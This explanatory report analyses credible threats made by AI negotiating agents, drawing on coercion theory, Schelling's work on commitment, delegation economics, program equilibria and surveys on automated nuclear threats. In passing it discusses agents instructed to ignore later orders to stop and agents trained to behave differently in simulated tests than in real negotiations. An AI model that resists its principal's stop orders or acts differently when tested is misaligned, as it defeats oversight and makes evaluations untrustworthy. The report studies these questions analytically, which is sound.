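# Credible threats and threat execution by faithful AI negotiators

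## Threats, credibility and negotiating through an agent

Companies have begun to let AI agents negotiate for them, and an agent that can negotiate can also make threats. Suppose one firm's agent tells a smaller rival's agent that unless the rival leaves the Danish market by the end of June, the firm will run advertisements that damage the rival's reputation. The advertisements would cost the firm money and win it few customers. If the firm's managers had made the threat themselves, the rival might well have ignored it, guessing that they would reconsider the cost after a refusal and back down. That guess is less safe with an agent, because software that reliably follows its owner's instructions might carry out the threat. A rival that knows this may decide to leave Denmark. If it refuses anyway and the advertisements run, both firms lose, perhaps against the wishes of everyone who works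 at either.

In economics and law, the *principal* is the person, firm or state on whose behalf someone acts. The *delegate*, a human or a machine, bargains for the principal. The *threatener* makes the threat and the *target* receives it. The Danish case has two principals and two delegates, and any harm would fall on a principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a large language model plus surrounding software that lets it plan a step, act through its tools, observe the result and repeat. The delegates in the Danish case are AI agents in this sense, so one with access to the firm's advertising account can place the advertisements as well as talk about them.

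AI researchers call a system *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants. Such a system can still fail through incompetence, and what its principal wants may be bad for everyone else. If a firm wants to frighten a rival out of Denmark, an intent-aligned delegate will try to do it. An AI agent can therefore make a threat, or carry one out, without malfunctioning.

### What AI agents negotiate in late 2026

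So far, the documented corporate use is mostly in supplier contracts. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to an MIT Sloan announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026). Walmart was an early customer of Pactum, whose niche Fortune (2021) described as the "long tail" of vendors, with contracts that are individually too small to justify a human negotiator's time but add up. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told the magazine that, by the company's own figures, a large customer like Walmart gained between 2.8% and 6.8% in profitability on each deal. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) repeats a statement from Pactum's website that Walmart has used the company's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers.

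Private individuals use agents too: the French technology site Clubic reports that personal agents in the United States haggle with customer service departments over their users' bills. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) notes that even companies that already have agents for supplier negotiation have not settled how much those agents may decide alone. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government's industry department, expect agents to deal increasingly often with counterparties from other organisations, including unknown ones. They warn that the resulting failures can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

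None of these accounts describes an agent threatening to harm anybody. But when a big buyer's agent tells a supplier that payment will now take longer, the supplier can guess that refusing might put the contract at risk. It is hard to say whether that pressure amounts to a threat of the Danish kind.

### Worse off than what?

A threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off for refusing, and an offer is a proposal to leave them better off for accepting. These definitions roughly follow Kiener's *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But threats and offers have the same form, since each ties something the recipient cares about to something the recipient does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* article illustrates this with "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company selling a cure.

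A proposal is a threat if the outcome its recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay started the modern discussion, called the "normal or natural or expected course of events" the *baseline*. A robber tells a passer-by that she will get hurt if she keeps her purse, which is a threat because people normally keep their purses without being hurt. A travel agent gives no holiday to a customer who does not pay, which is an offer because people who pay nothing normally get no holiday. In the Danish case, the firm made a threat because staying in Denmark and suffering the advertisements is worse for the rival than staying there as before. Had the firm promised the rival a large payment for leaving, a refusal would have left the rival where it was, and the proposal would have been an offer.

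"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, though, and the two conflict in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer measured against what usually happens, but plainly a threat measured against what ought to happen. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers, which gives the right verdict for the slave. Michael Gorr asked why, if the recipient's preference settles the matter there, it should not settle it everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's rule a utility that cuts off people who do not pay would be threatening them in the same sense as the robber. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than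 the recipient ought to be, which often means asking whether he would violate the recipient's rights. That test distinguishes the utility from the robber. But a police officer who shouts at a man to drop his gun or be shot is within her rights, and those who want a morally neutral account of coercion insist, as Kiener reports, that she is still coercing him.

The baseline is least stable in commerce. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were last week, but *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Harry Frankfurt's view, reports his objection that the merchant has only made a poorer offer. A buyer's agent that demands longer payment terms is in much the same position. The supplier loses relative to last year's contract, but not relative to what the buyer owes anyone after that contract runs out.

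A second test concerns the threatener's motives instead of the target's situation. Nozick's example is an employer who announces, before a vote on joining a union, that the business will close if the union wins. *Coercion* (2026), the companion handout on Nozick, sets out his verdicts. If the employer would much rather stay open and has adopted the policy of closing only to sway the vote, the announcement is a threat. Nozick gives the same verdict if the employer is indifferent between closing and staying open. If the employer would prefer to close a unionised plant and tells the workers only to inform them, the announcement is a *warning*. The case is disputed if the employer would close anyway but mentions it in the hope of changing votes. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning too, because the hope explains why the employer speaks, not why the plant would close. A teacher who tells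 a lazy pupil that he is going to fail is in the same position.

The rest of this report uses *threat* narrowly, to mean a declared intention to harm the target unless it complies, where the harm would not otherwise be in the threatener's interest. By this definition, a buyer is bargaining hard if it has a cheaper supplier waiting and says so, but it is making a threat if it has no other supplier and its agent announces that it will leave the shelves empty rather than pay within thirty days.

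Motives are hard to see from outside, so American courts in labour cases have relied on what the employer can show to be true. In the Ninth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. Four Winds Industries, Inc., Respondent* (1976), the employer's leaflets had told workers that a union would make unacceptable demands and that a strike would follow, in which the strikers would lose their jobs to permanent replacements. The judges found no prediction "capable of proof" in this and called it a "thinly veiled threat", without needing to determine the employer's motives.

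Researchers who study bargaining between AI agents have a similar problem, since they must label thousands of messages by their wording. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts a message as a threat if it conveys that the sender will worsen the other side's position unless the other side changes. Aggressive tone does not count, and neither do remarks that the talks may fail or that the rules of the game will impose some consequence. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) also excludes firm refusals and neutral explanations of the rules. Its example of threatening language is an agent saying it will take all of a certain stone and get both agents annulled if its partner does not leave the stone to it.

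That last example fits the narrow definition well, because the speaker would suffer too. The traffic study's example, "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further", may not fit it, because raising one's claim could be profitable. Neither rule requires that the sender would rather not do what it announces, so a count of threats made by either rule will include some warnings and some hard bargaining. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, start from a still broader idea, coercion between agents, which they define as a process that changes the target's incentives through threatened and imposed costs. They add that a cost to an AI agent need not involve felt harm. It can be the loss of a tool, or of the chance to finish its task.

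### Deterrence and compellence

The Danish threat is meant to make the rival do something. If the firm's agent had instead told the rival to stay out of Norway, where the rival had never traded, the threat would have been meant to keep the rival from acting. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling called the second kind of threat *deterrence* and coined the word *compellence* for the first.

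Deterrent and compellent threats differ mainly in who has to move. Schelling illustrates this with two cars. If I park across your path, I need only sit there, and you decide whether to collide. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash. A deterrer can wait indefinitely, since the aim is for nothing to happen, but a compellent threat needs a deadline that is long enough for the target to comply and short enough that it can't ignore the threat. Often the threatener must begin the punishment and promise to stop, as in a blockade, because nobody believes in the punishment until it has started. The firm, for example, might have to start running advertisements in May.

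Compellent demands are also vaguer than deterrent ones. A rival told to stay out of Norway knows what is required, but one told to leave Denmark may not know whether it can still honour its guarantees to Danish customers or ship to them from a warehouse in Malmö. The target also needs some assurance that compliance will end the matter, and that it will not be told to leave Sweden next. Schelling notes that every coercive threat carries an implicit promise not to do the harm if the other side obeys, and that this promise is harder to believe when the threat is compellent.

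Human negotiators can work out many of the details of a threat as they go. If a firm uses an AI agent with fixed instructions to threaten a rival into leaving the Danish market, it has to decide beforehand what counts as leaving, when the deadline falls, and how the agent should treat a rival that has closed its Danish shops but kept its Danish website.

### The credibility problem

On Nozick's analysis, coercion requires one person to announce a consequence that would make an action less attractive to another, with the aim of stopping them from doing it. The other person must believe the announcement and hold back at least partly to avoid the consequence. Most theorists accept that the target must give in, so a threat the target defies is at most attempted coercion. "Threat" is therefore a better word than "coercion" for what follows, where the defied threats are often the most interesting.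 A threat's *credibility* is the degree to which the target believes that the threatener will carry it out if the target refuses.

A numerical example shows why credibility is hard to achieve. The units are arbitrary (they could be millions of euros), and 0 represents the situation before the message.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target concedes | +4 | −4 |
| The target refuses and the threatener executes the threat | −2 | −10 |
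| The target refuses and the threatener retreats | 0 | 0 |

*Execution* means carrying out the threatened harm after the target has refused. The threatener makes its threat, and the target concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener executes or retreats. Game theorists solve such a game backwards, from the last decision to the first.

Once the target has refused, the advertisements can no longer change its answer. Running them would cost the threatener 2 and dropping them would cost nothing, so the threatener retreats. The target can predict this, so it compares a loss of 4 if it concedes with a loss of 0 if it refuses, and it refuses. The threatener can in turn foresee the refusal, so it knows that making the threat will give it the same payoff as staying silent.

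Yet if the target had been certain of execution, it would have conceded, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, describes coercion as making the victim better off complying once he takes the penalty into account, and these payoffs meet that description. The threat fails only because the target doesn't believe it, and the threatener would gain 4 if it did. A harsher threat wouldn't help. Replacing −10 with −1,000 leaves the solution unchanged, because the target's loss plays no part in the threatener's last decision.

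Whether a threat is credible depends on the threatener's own payoff from carrying it out. Suppose the advertisements attracted enough new customers to bring the firm +1 instead of −2. The firm would then run them after a refusal, and the target, knowing this, would concede. But harming the target would then be in the firm's interest anyway, so its message would be a warning, or at most Nozick's disputed middle case. The credibility problem therefore follows from the definition of a threat, not from these particular numbers.

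The numbers also illustrate the baseline test. The target gets 0 if nobody approaches it, −4 if it concedes, and −10 if it refuses and the threatener executes the threat. Conceding and refusing would then both leave the target worse off than if it had been left alone, which makes the proposal a threat and, roughly, extortion. With a plain offer, the target would stay at 0 if it refused and gain if it accepted.

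The calculation makes the strong assumptions that both sides know the payoffs, that they meet only once, and that the payoffs include everything the threatener cares about. A firm that plans to threaten many other rivals may want a reputation for doing what it says, in which case −2 overstates its loss from carrying out the threat. Angry people sometimes accept a loss to hurt whoever defied them. The example therefore shows the difficulty a threatener faces when the target expects it to act on its interests when the time comes to carry out the threat, but it does not prove that nobody ever carries out a threat at a loss.

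Governments have long faced this problem. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. He pointed out that states sometimes bluff, and sometimes threaten sincerely and then change their minds when the moment comes. The second possibility damages credibility more than the first. A manager can make a threat sincerely in May and still see no reason in July, once the other side has refused, to spend 2 on carrying it out when she would gain nothing. To solve this, the threatener needs a *commitment*, a step that removes or penalises its later option to back out, as when a general burns the bridge behind his army. Handing the decision to an agent may be such a step, depending on how the agent decides.

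### Two meanings of a faithful delegate

Suppose the managers instruct their AI agent in May to demand that the rival leave Denmark by 30 June, and to run the advertisements if the rival refuses. The rival refuses, but by then the managers would prefer to drop the matter. What does a faithful agent do?

An agent that is *faithful to the instruction* does what its principal told it to do at the start, even if the principal would now prefer otherwise. It runs the advertisements, so the firm loses 2 and the rival loses 10. An agent that is *faithful to current wishes* does what the principal wants at the moment of action. It retreats, and both sides stay at 0.

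People often blur the two when they talk about obedient or aligned AI. The definition of intent alignment does not separate them either, because "what its principal wants" does not specify *when* the principal wants it. For most tasks the difference is small. A buyer's agent told to get the best price on cardboard boxes will rarely find that its principal no longer wants them. With threats the difference is almost certain to appear, because a threat is by definition a plan to do something that will look like a bad idea when the time comes.

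Reliability alone therefore does not make a threat more credible. An agent faithful to its principal's current wishes will back down after a refusal for the same reasons its principal would. A target that knows this has no more reason to concede to the agent than to the managers. An agent removes the comparison between −2 and 0 from the last decision only if it is faithful to the original instruction and that instruction was to carry out the threat, rather than to threaten and then back down.

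Real agents will probably be mixtures, and their makers are still deciding on the mix. Clubic, citing unnamed sources of the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is preparing negotiation norms for its agents. One question for the company is when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation. It has also studied using a signed document in which the user sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic likens this to the *mandat* of French civil law, under which a representative can do nothing outside the principal's limits. Going back to the user makes the agent more likely to act on the user's current wishes. A signed mandate ties it more closely to the original instruction, but only to a degree, because a document that permits the Danish advertisements does not oblige the agent to run them after the client has cooled off. Nothing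 in Clubic's account suggests that Anthropic had threats in mind with either idea.

The rival cannot tell from the message which kind of agent sent it, because both kinds would write the same words in May and behave differently only after a refusal.

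## How delegation makes a threat believable

The Danish rival can still estimate how likely the advertisements are to run if it refuses. Call this *q*, the *execution probability*: the chance that the threatener carries out its threat after a refusal. In the running example, refusing costs the rival 10 with probability q and nothing otherwise, or 10q on average, while conceding costs it 4 for certain. The rival therefore does better to concede once 10q exceeds 4, that is, once q is above 0.4. (This assumes that it cares only about the average. A small company that would go bankrupt after losing 10 might give in sooner.)

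If an agent follows its principal's current wishes, q is near 0, because the principal prefers to retreat once the rival refuses, but if the agent is bound to the May instruction, q is near 1, barring a technical fault. A rival that believes half the firms in this position have bound their agents should put q at about 0.5 and concede, even if this agent would have backed down.

The threshold of 0.4 is what the target loses by conceding divided by the threatened harm, so it falls as the harm grows. A harsher threat achieves nothing if the threatener is certain to back down. But if the target is unsure what kind of delegate it faces, raising the harm from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.004, and the target might then concede even to an agent that it expects to back down. A threat that large would be harder to believe if it came from human managers. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An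 Essay on Bargaining* that this is the only sense in which a deterrent threat can be too large. For a bound agent, q need not fall as the harm rises.

### Schelling's ways of binding oneself

Most methods of raising q are much older than AI. Schelling's essay describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't go above $16,000. Saying so is not enough if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he is no longer willing to go above $16,000, and the seller can either accept that price or keep the house.

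The bet attaches a penalty to backing down, and the Danish firm could do the same. If the firm loses P by retreating, its payoff is −P from retreating and −2 from executing the threat, so it executes only if P is greater than 2. With a penalty of 1, it would still retreat and would be 1 poorer. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) works through a similar case, in which a commitment with too small a penalty is a loss that the player would inflict on himself.

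Often the penalty for backing down is a damaged reputation. A union that also bargains with other plants can make sure that everybody hears of any retreat, which makes retreating more damaging. This works only if the people whose opinion matters learn both what the union demanded and what it got. A threat in a private message between two agents therefore puts very little reputation at risk. Staking a reputation too often also makes each commitment less believable. Schelling reads the US Congress's 1955 resolution on defending Formosa (now Taiwan) as a public ritual for committing the country, and adds that Congress would have devalued such resolutions by passing one for every small territory it cared about.

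An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat. When an enemy threatened his Greek troops, Xenophon placed them with their backs to an impassable ravine so that the enemy could see they had to fight. Schelling compares such moves to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which holds whoever was last able to prevent an accident responsible for it. If a threatener visibly gives up his own last chance to prevent the harm, the target is left to decide whether it happens.

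The threatener can also leave part of the outcome to chance. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says he will tip it over and drown both people aboard unless the other one rows. If he starts rocking the boat, so that it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, the other has a reason to row. The risk is believable because it doesn't depend on his preferring to drown. Leaving the outcome to chance also reduces the expected harm to the threatener if the threat fails. In Schelling's example, a state that threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, and meets defiance, still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding the war. The Danish firm would only need a device that runs the advertisements with probability 0.5 after a refusal, which would reduce its average loss from 2 to 1. But the device has to act by itself, because a manager who must approve the campaign after the device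 selects it faces the same choice between −2 and 0 as before.

Finally, the threatener can hand the decision to an agent, such as one who has his own reasons to carry out the threat. An insurance company threatens to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later accident cases. Another of Schelling's examples is the use of sadists to guard prisoners. In one of his numerical games, a player nets 3 instead of 1 by irrevocably giving his move to a delegate with different interests, even after paying the delegate out of his own winnings.

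The other way is to give an ordinary agent instructions that are visible and hard to change. The house buyer might be an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Some armies have given orders that are even harder to change. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop, issued in the government's name, as false. The Swiss army gave its soldiers a similar order in 1940. Schelling thought these orders were mainly for discipline and morale, but an officer who is faithful to one fights on even if the real government tells him to stop. An AI agent told to ignore any later order to stop would be in much the same position, except that its principal can usually switch it off.

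### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides the costly signals that state leaders use into two types. A leader *ties her hands* by making herself worse off later if she doesn't follow through, typically because her own public will punish her for backing down. She *sinks costs* by spending money up front, for instance to mobilise troops, that she can't recover whatever happens afterwards.

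Under the Danish payoffs, if the firm ties its hands with a penalty of 3 for retreating, its payoff from retreat falls from 0 to −3 while execution stays at −2, so it now prefers to execute. If it instead spends 3 on preparing the campaign, and running the campaign would cost another 2, retreat yields −3 and execution −5, so it still retreats. Sunk costs can still persuade a target that is unsure of the threatener's payoffs, because a firm that expected to back down would be unlikely to spend the money. In the running example both sides know the payoffs, so the target learns nothing from the spending.

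Many real moves do both. Slantchev argues this for military actions, and advertising can work the same way. Suppose the firm's loss of 2 is entirely the price of advertising space, which it pays in May with no right to a refund. Running the advertisements then costs nothing more, so the firm is indifferent between executing the threat and retreating, and a little annoyance with the rival would be enough to make it execute.

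In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely. They also never bluff with either signal, and Fearon found it puzzling that this logic doesn't seem to hold in all real cases. Binding an agent to its instruction is a way of tying hands. The principal loses almost nothing by it unless the target refuses, and then loses the full 2. Binding is therefore attractive for the reasons Fearon gives, and his finding about the risk of war applies to it too.

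### Managers with public contracts

Economists developed a theory of strategic delegation in the 1980s, mostly to explain how companies compete. John Vickers published the original formal model in 1985. The principals first play a game of appointing agents, and the agents then play the actual game, as Anni Leskelä's essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* summarises it.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study two firms. Each has an owner who cares only about profit and a manager whose pay the owner can design. The owner gives the manager an incentive to maximise

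α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

If α is 1, the manager maximises profit. If α is below 1, the manager behaves as if each unit cost α times its true cost, and so produces more. When the firms compete by choosing quantities, a rival manager who knows about this contract expects the extra output and cuts her own, which is why the owner wrote the contract that way.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the market price is 40 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. Fershtman and Judd's formulas then give the following profits, before subtracting the managers' pay.

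| Contracts | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 100 | 100 |
| Only firm 1 rewards sales (α = 0.25) | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| Both firms reward sales (α = 0.4) | 72 | 72 |

An owner gains at the other's expense by being the only one to commit, but if both commit, both end up worse off than if neither had. The way an owner should distort a manager's incentives also depends on the market. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, owners pay their managers to keep sales low, which encourages rivals to raise their prices as well. So a principal can sometimes benefit from giving a delegate incentives that make it less aggressive than the principal.

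This works only if the rival manager knows the contract. Fershtman and Judd assume that she does. They argue that firms seldom change such contracts, that managers who compete repeatedly would eventually learn each other's incentives, and that every owner would want her manager's incentives to be common knowledge. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a simpler arrangement, closer to the Danish case, in which a player commits to strategy X by delegating to an agent with an irreversible instruction to play it.

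### Secret and renegotiable contracts

Now suppose the Danish firm says that its agent has orders to execute, and the rival has no way of checking. The rival's answer cannot depend on orders that it doesn't see. The firm therefore loses nothing by secretly ordering the agent to retreat, and it saves 2 whenever the rival refuses. The rival can work this out, so it has little reason to believe what the firm says about the orders. (If the rival were certain to give in, the firm would not care what the secret orders were, since nobody would ever test them. But even a small chance of refusal makes the order to retreat the better one.)

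Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concludes that contracts outsiders cannot observe cannot serve as commitments, in the sense that they don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes (those from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone). The result requires common knowledge that some contract would solve the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a clause that the principal wrote only to motivate the agent or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect.

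With AI agents, this exception could matter more than the rule. A software company might build negotiating agents that stick rigidly to their instructions only so that suppliers cannot talk them into bad deals. If everyone in the industry knows the product works this way, threats made through it become more credible, even though the company didn't design it for threats and outsiders haven't read a particular client's instructions.

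Renegotiation is a separate problem, because even a public contract commits nobody if the parties can quietly cancel it. The seller of the house could find the person who took the buyer's bet and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments move the negotiation to somebody else, who the parties hope will be harder to reach or less inclined to give way. In the Danish case, the firm itself wants the release. If it had promised a human agent a bonus of 1 for running the campaign, after a refusal it could pay him the same 1 not to run it. He would be no worse off and the firm would save 2. If the agent is software, the firm doesn't need to pay a bonus, because a manager can just edit the instruction.

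### What a machine delegate would need

An AI agent can make a threat more believable than the principal's own word only if the target can observe the instruction, the principal cannot revoke it, and the agent can carry it out. The third condition is the easiest to meet in 2026. An agent with a budget and access to the firm's advertising account can place the threatened advertisements without help, though a publisher might reject them.

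Making the instruction irrevocable is hard. Even if the firm truthfully shows the rival an instruction to run the campaign on 1 July and ignore any later order to stop, its managers can still cancel the credit card, change the password on the advertising account or shut down the server. The firm may also have a rule that a human approves all large payments, which would return the decision to someone who prefers 0 to −2. None of these overrides needs to appear in the agent's code or instructions. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of Leskelä's essay, makes a similar point about far more advanced systems. Even if one such system could inspect another's internal structure in detail, it would struggle to make sure that the other hadn't secretly changed something relevant in its surroundings beforehand.

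A third party might help. In a footnote, Schelling imagines institutions that buy contractual claims and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so that appealing to them in any single case is useless. A company that hosted negotiating agents and had never released a client from an instruction could serve the same purpose for AI negotiators. The Danish firm would then have nobody to appeal to in July. This is speculation, and the host would have to accept the legal risk of carrying out threats that its client wanted to withdraw.

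### Inspecting the agent

If the firm showed the rival everything and the delegate were a short conventional program, the rival's engineers could find the line that starts the campaign after a refusal. But a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do on 1 July. Leskelä notes that modern training produces opaque networks, unlike the elegant systems able to check each other's source code that early discussions of AI safety often assumed. She thought that early AI systems might be poor at making credible commitments even if they exceeded human ability elsewhere, and that their successors might redesign themselves to be more transparent.

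She illustrates how hard the reading is by pointing out that researchers still can't explain most of what a nematode worm does from the wiring of its 302 neurons. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* doubted the comparison because, as far as they knew, researchers have the worm's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, whereas all of an AI's weights can be available. The commenter also thought advanced AIs might well find it easier to scrutinise each other than to hide their intentions. Neither side has much evidence about negotiating agents.

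Testing an agent is more practical than reading its network. Another commenter suggested that agents who cannot interpret each other's networks could still simulate each other in invented situations. The rival could borrow a copy of the firm's agent, refuse its demand in 200 simulated negotiations and count how often the copy tries to start the campaign. If it does so 190 times, the rival can estimate q at roughly 0.95 for that copy. A rough estimate is enough, because the rival only needs to know whether q is above 0.4. But if the agent can tell a simulation from a real negotiation, the firm could train it to carry out the threat in simulations but back down in real negotiations. Safety testers usually worry about the reverse, a system that behaves better under test than in use.

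The written instruction is easier to inspect than the weights because the rival's lawyers can read it. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), suggests that a developer could do something similar for the model as a whole by putting strong bargaining norms into its specification, the document that describes how the model should behave, and letting others audit it. Such an audit shows how the system is supposed to behave, but the target would still need the tests to find out whether it behaves that way.

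### Programs that read each other

Theorists have studied the case of perfect inspection. Their standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version in which the players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code before they act. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*.

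The same transparency can support threats. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two programs disagree. A firm with such a program would press its full demand only on rivals whose programs visibly give in, so rivals would want programs that visibly refuse. Two programs that both demand too much would still fight.

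Tennenholtz's solution is brittle because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their text differs by one character. Later work, including DiGiovanni and Clifton's, uses programs that respond to what the other program does instead of to its exact text.

In a program game, the program a player submits is by definition the one that plays, but nobody enforces this between real companies. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that current systems could not achieve such transparency, and treated it as an upper bound on what future systems might achieve. In his 2026 model, DiGiovanni still lists interpretability tools that make commitments verifiable among the things AIs *might* develop, and he assumes for simplicity that every commitment is fully credible.

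### Is it the real agent?

The Danish firm could show the rival one agent and connect another to the advertising account. A cryptographic fingerprint would let the rival confirm that two files are identical, but not that the firm will use either of them in July. The firm could also deploy the agent that the rival inspected alongside a second one with the authority to cancel its bookings. To rule this out, someone other than the firm would have to control or watch the machine, the account and the money. The commenter who was optimistic about scrutiny suggested that an agent could commit in advance to using a particular network, for example through a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. That would work best if the threatened harm were a transaction on the record, such as destroying a deposit, and less well for a threat to advertise in Danish newspapers.

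Simple automatic devices avoid many of these problems. If the firm books and pays for a campaign that it cannot cancel unless the rival leaves, the rival can check the booking by phoning the publisher, without having to interpret a neural network. Leskelä's military example is the Soviet nuclear control system, which sensor readings alone could presumably trigger. The Soviet Union apparently told outsiders little about it and so lost much of the deterrent effect. However, simple devices handle detail poorly. A booking provides no way to decide whether a rival that has closed its Danish shops but still ships from Malmö has left the market. A firm that wanted a believable threat in 2026 might therefore use an AI agent to conduct the talks and a prepaid booking to carry out the threat.

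Such a firm could also show the rival its agent's written instruction and, if it has the right to share the model, lend out a copy for testing. It is still speculative whether anyone could read a commitment from a model's weights or prove that no hidden override exists. A target's estimate of q will probably come from cruder evidence, such as how often the same product has carried out threats for other clients and how easily its users can stop it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people concede more often when a machine will carry out the threat.

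Verification also needs help from the target, who usually gains nothing by making the threatener more convincing. In a trade, both parties gain if they can check each other's promises, so both may be willing to pay for audits and tests. For this reason, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* predicts that AI systems will find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, with simple destructive devices as a likely exception. It compares the extortionist to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill his hostages. The Danish rival can decline to test the copy or phone the publisher, but it still has to answer the demand. If it believes that half of such agents are bound to their instructions, conceding remains its better choice.

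## Whether people yield more to threats a machine will carry out

The Danish rival should concede if it believes that q is above 0.4. Experiments can test whether people put q higher when a machine will carry out the threat, and whether they then give in more often. In the most direct test so far, *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) presented British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs) with a Russian nuclear threat and varied whether Vladimir Putin or a computer would decide on the launch. They expected the computer to commit Putin more firmly than a public promise could, since a leader who has only made a promise must still choose to launch.

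### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that the UK has a treaty duty to defend. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

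About half of the respondents in the first survey read that Putin himself would make the final decision. The others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected the missiles or aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

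Respondents then estimated q for this threat, the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they would support or oppose the UK crossing the line with its allies. Schwartz and Horowitz used these answers to measure whether the threat worked.

A September 2023 survey covered 800 UK citizens, and a February 2024 survey covered about 1,060 more. The February survey dropped the sentences about who had the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. A survey of 117 MPs in October 2024 kept this milder wording. Because so few MPs were available, each saw both versions in random order.

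| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens (2023) | About 1,060 citizens (2024) | 117 MPs (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

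The 2023 survey fits the theory best. Automation made the threat more believable, and the share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. In the 2024 survey, citizens again found the automated threat more believable. They were also less willing to defy it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

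The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whoever made the decision, but support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the computer made it, a difference of ten or eleven people in a group of 117. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gives the shift on the seven-point scale as 2.8 to 3.0. It also includes a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, after which the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. The estimate rose to 38.5% when Putin made the nuclear threat explicit and to 39.1% when he automated it, so nearly all of the increase came from making the threat explicit.

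### Why the MPs backed down

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers, one of which is uncertainty. An MP might put the chance of a launch at 39% in both cases but be much less sure of that figure for the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it during a crisis. The MP might then back down to be safe. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving could be infinite.

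But somebody who cares only about the average loss would treat a q known to be 0.39 the same as a q equally likely to be 0 or 0.78. The explanation works only if MPs dislike unknown odds as such, which is plausible, since many people do. The comparison with Pascal adds little, because if nuclear war counts as an infinite loss, a 38.5% chance that Putin orders it is already reason enough to back down.

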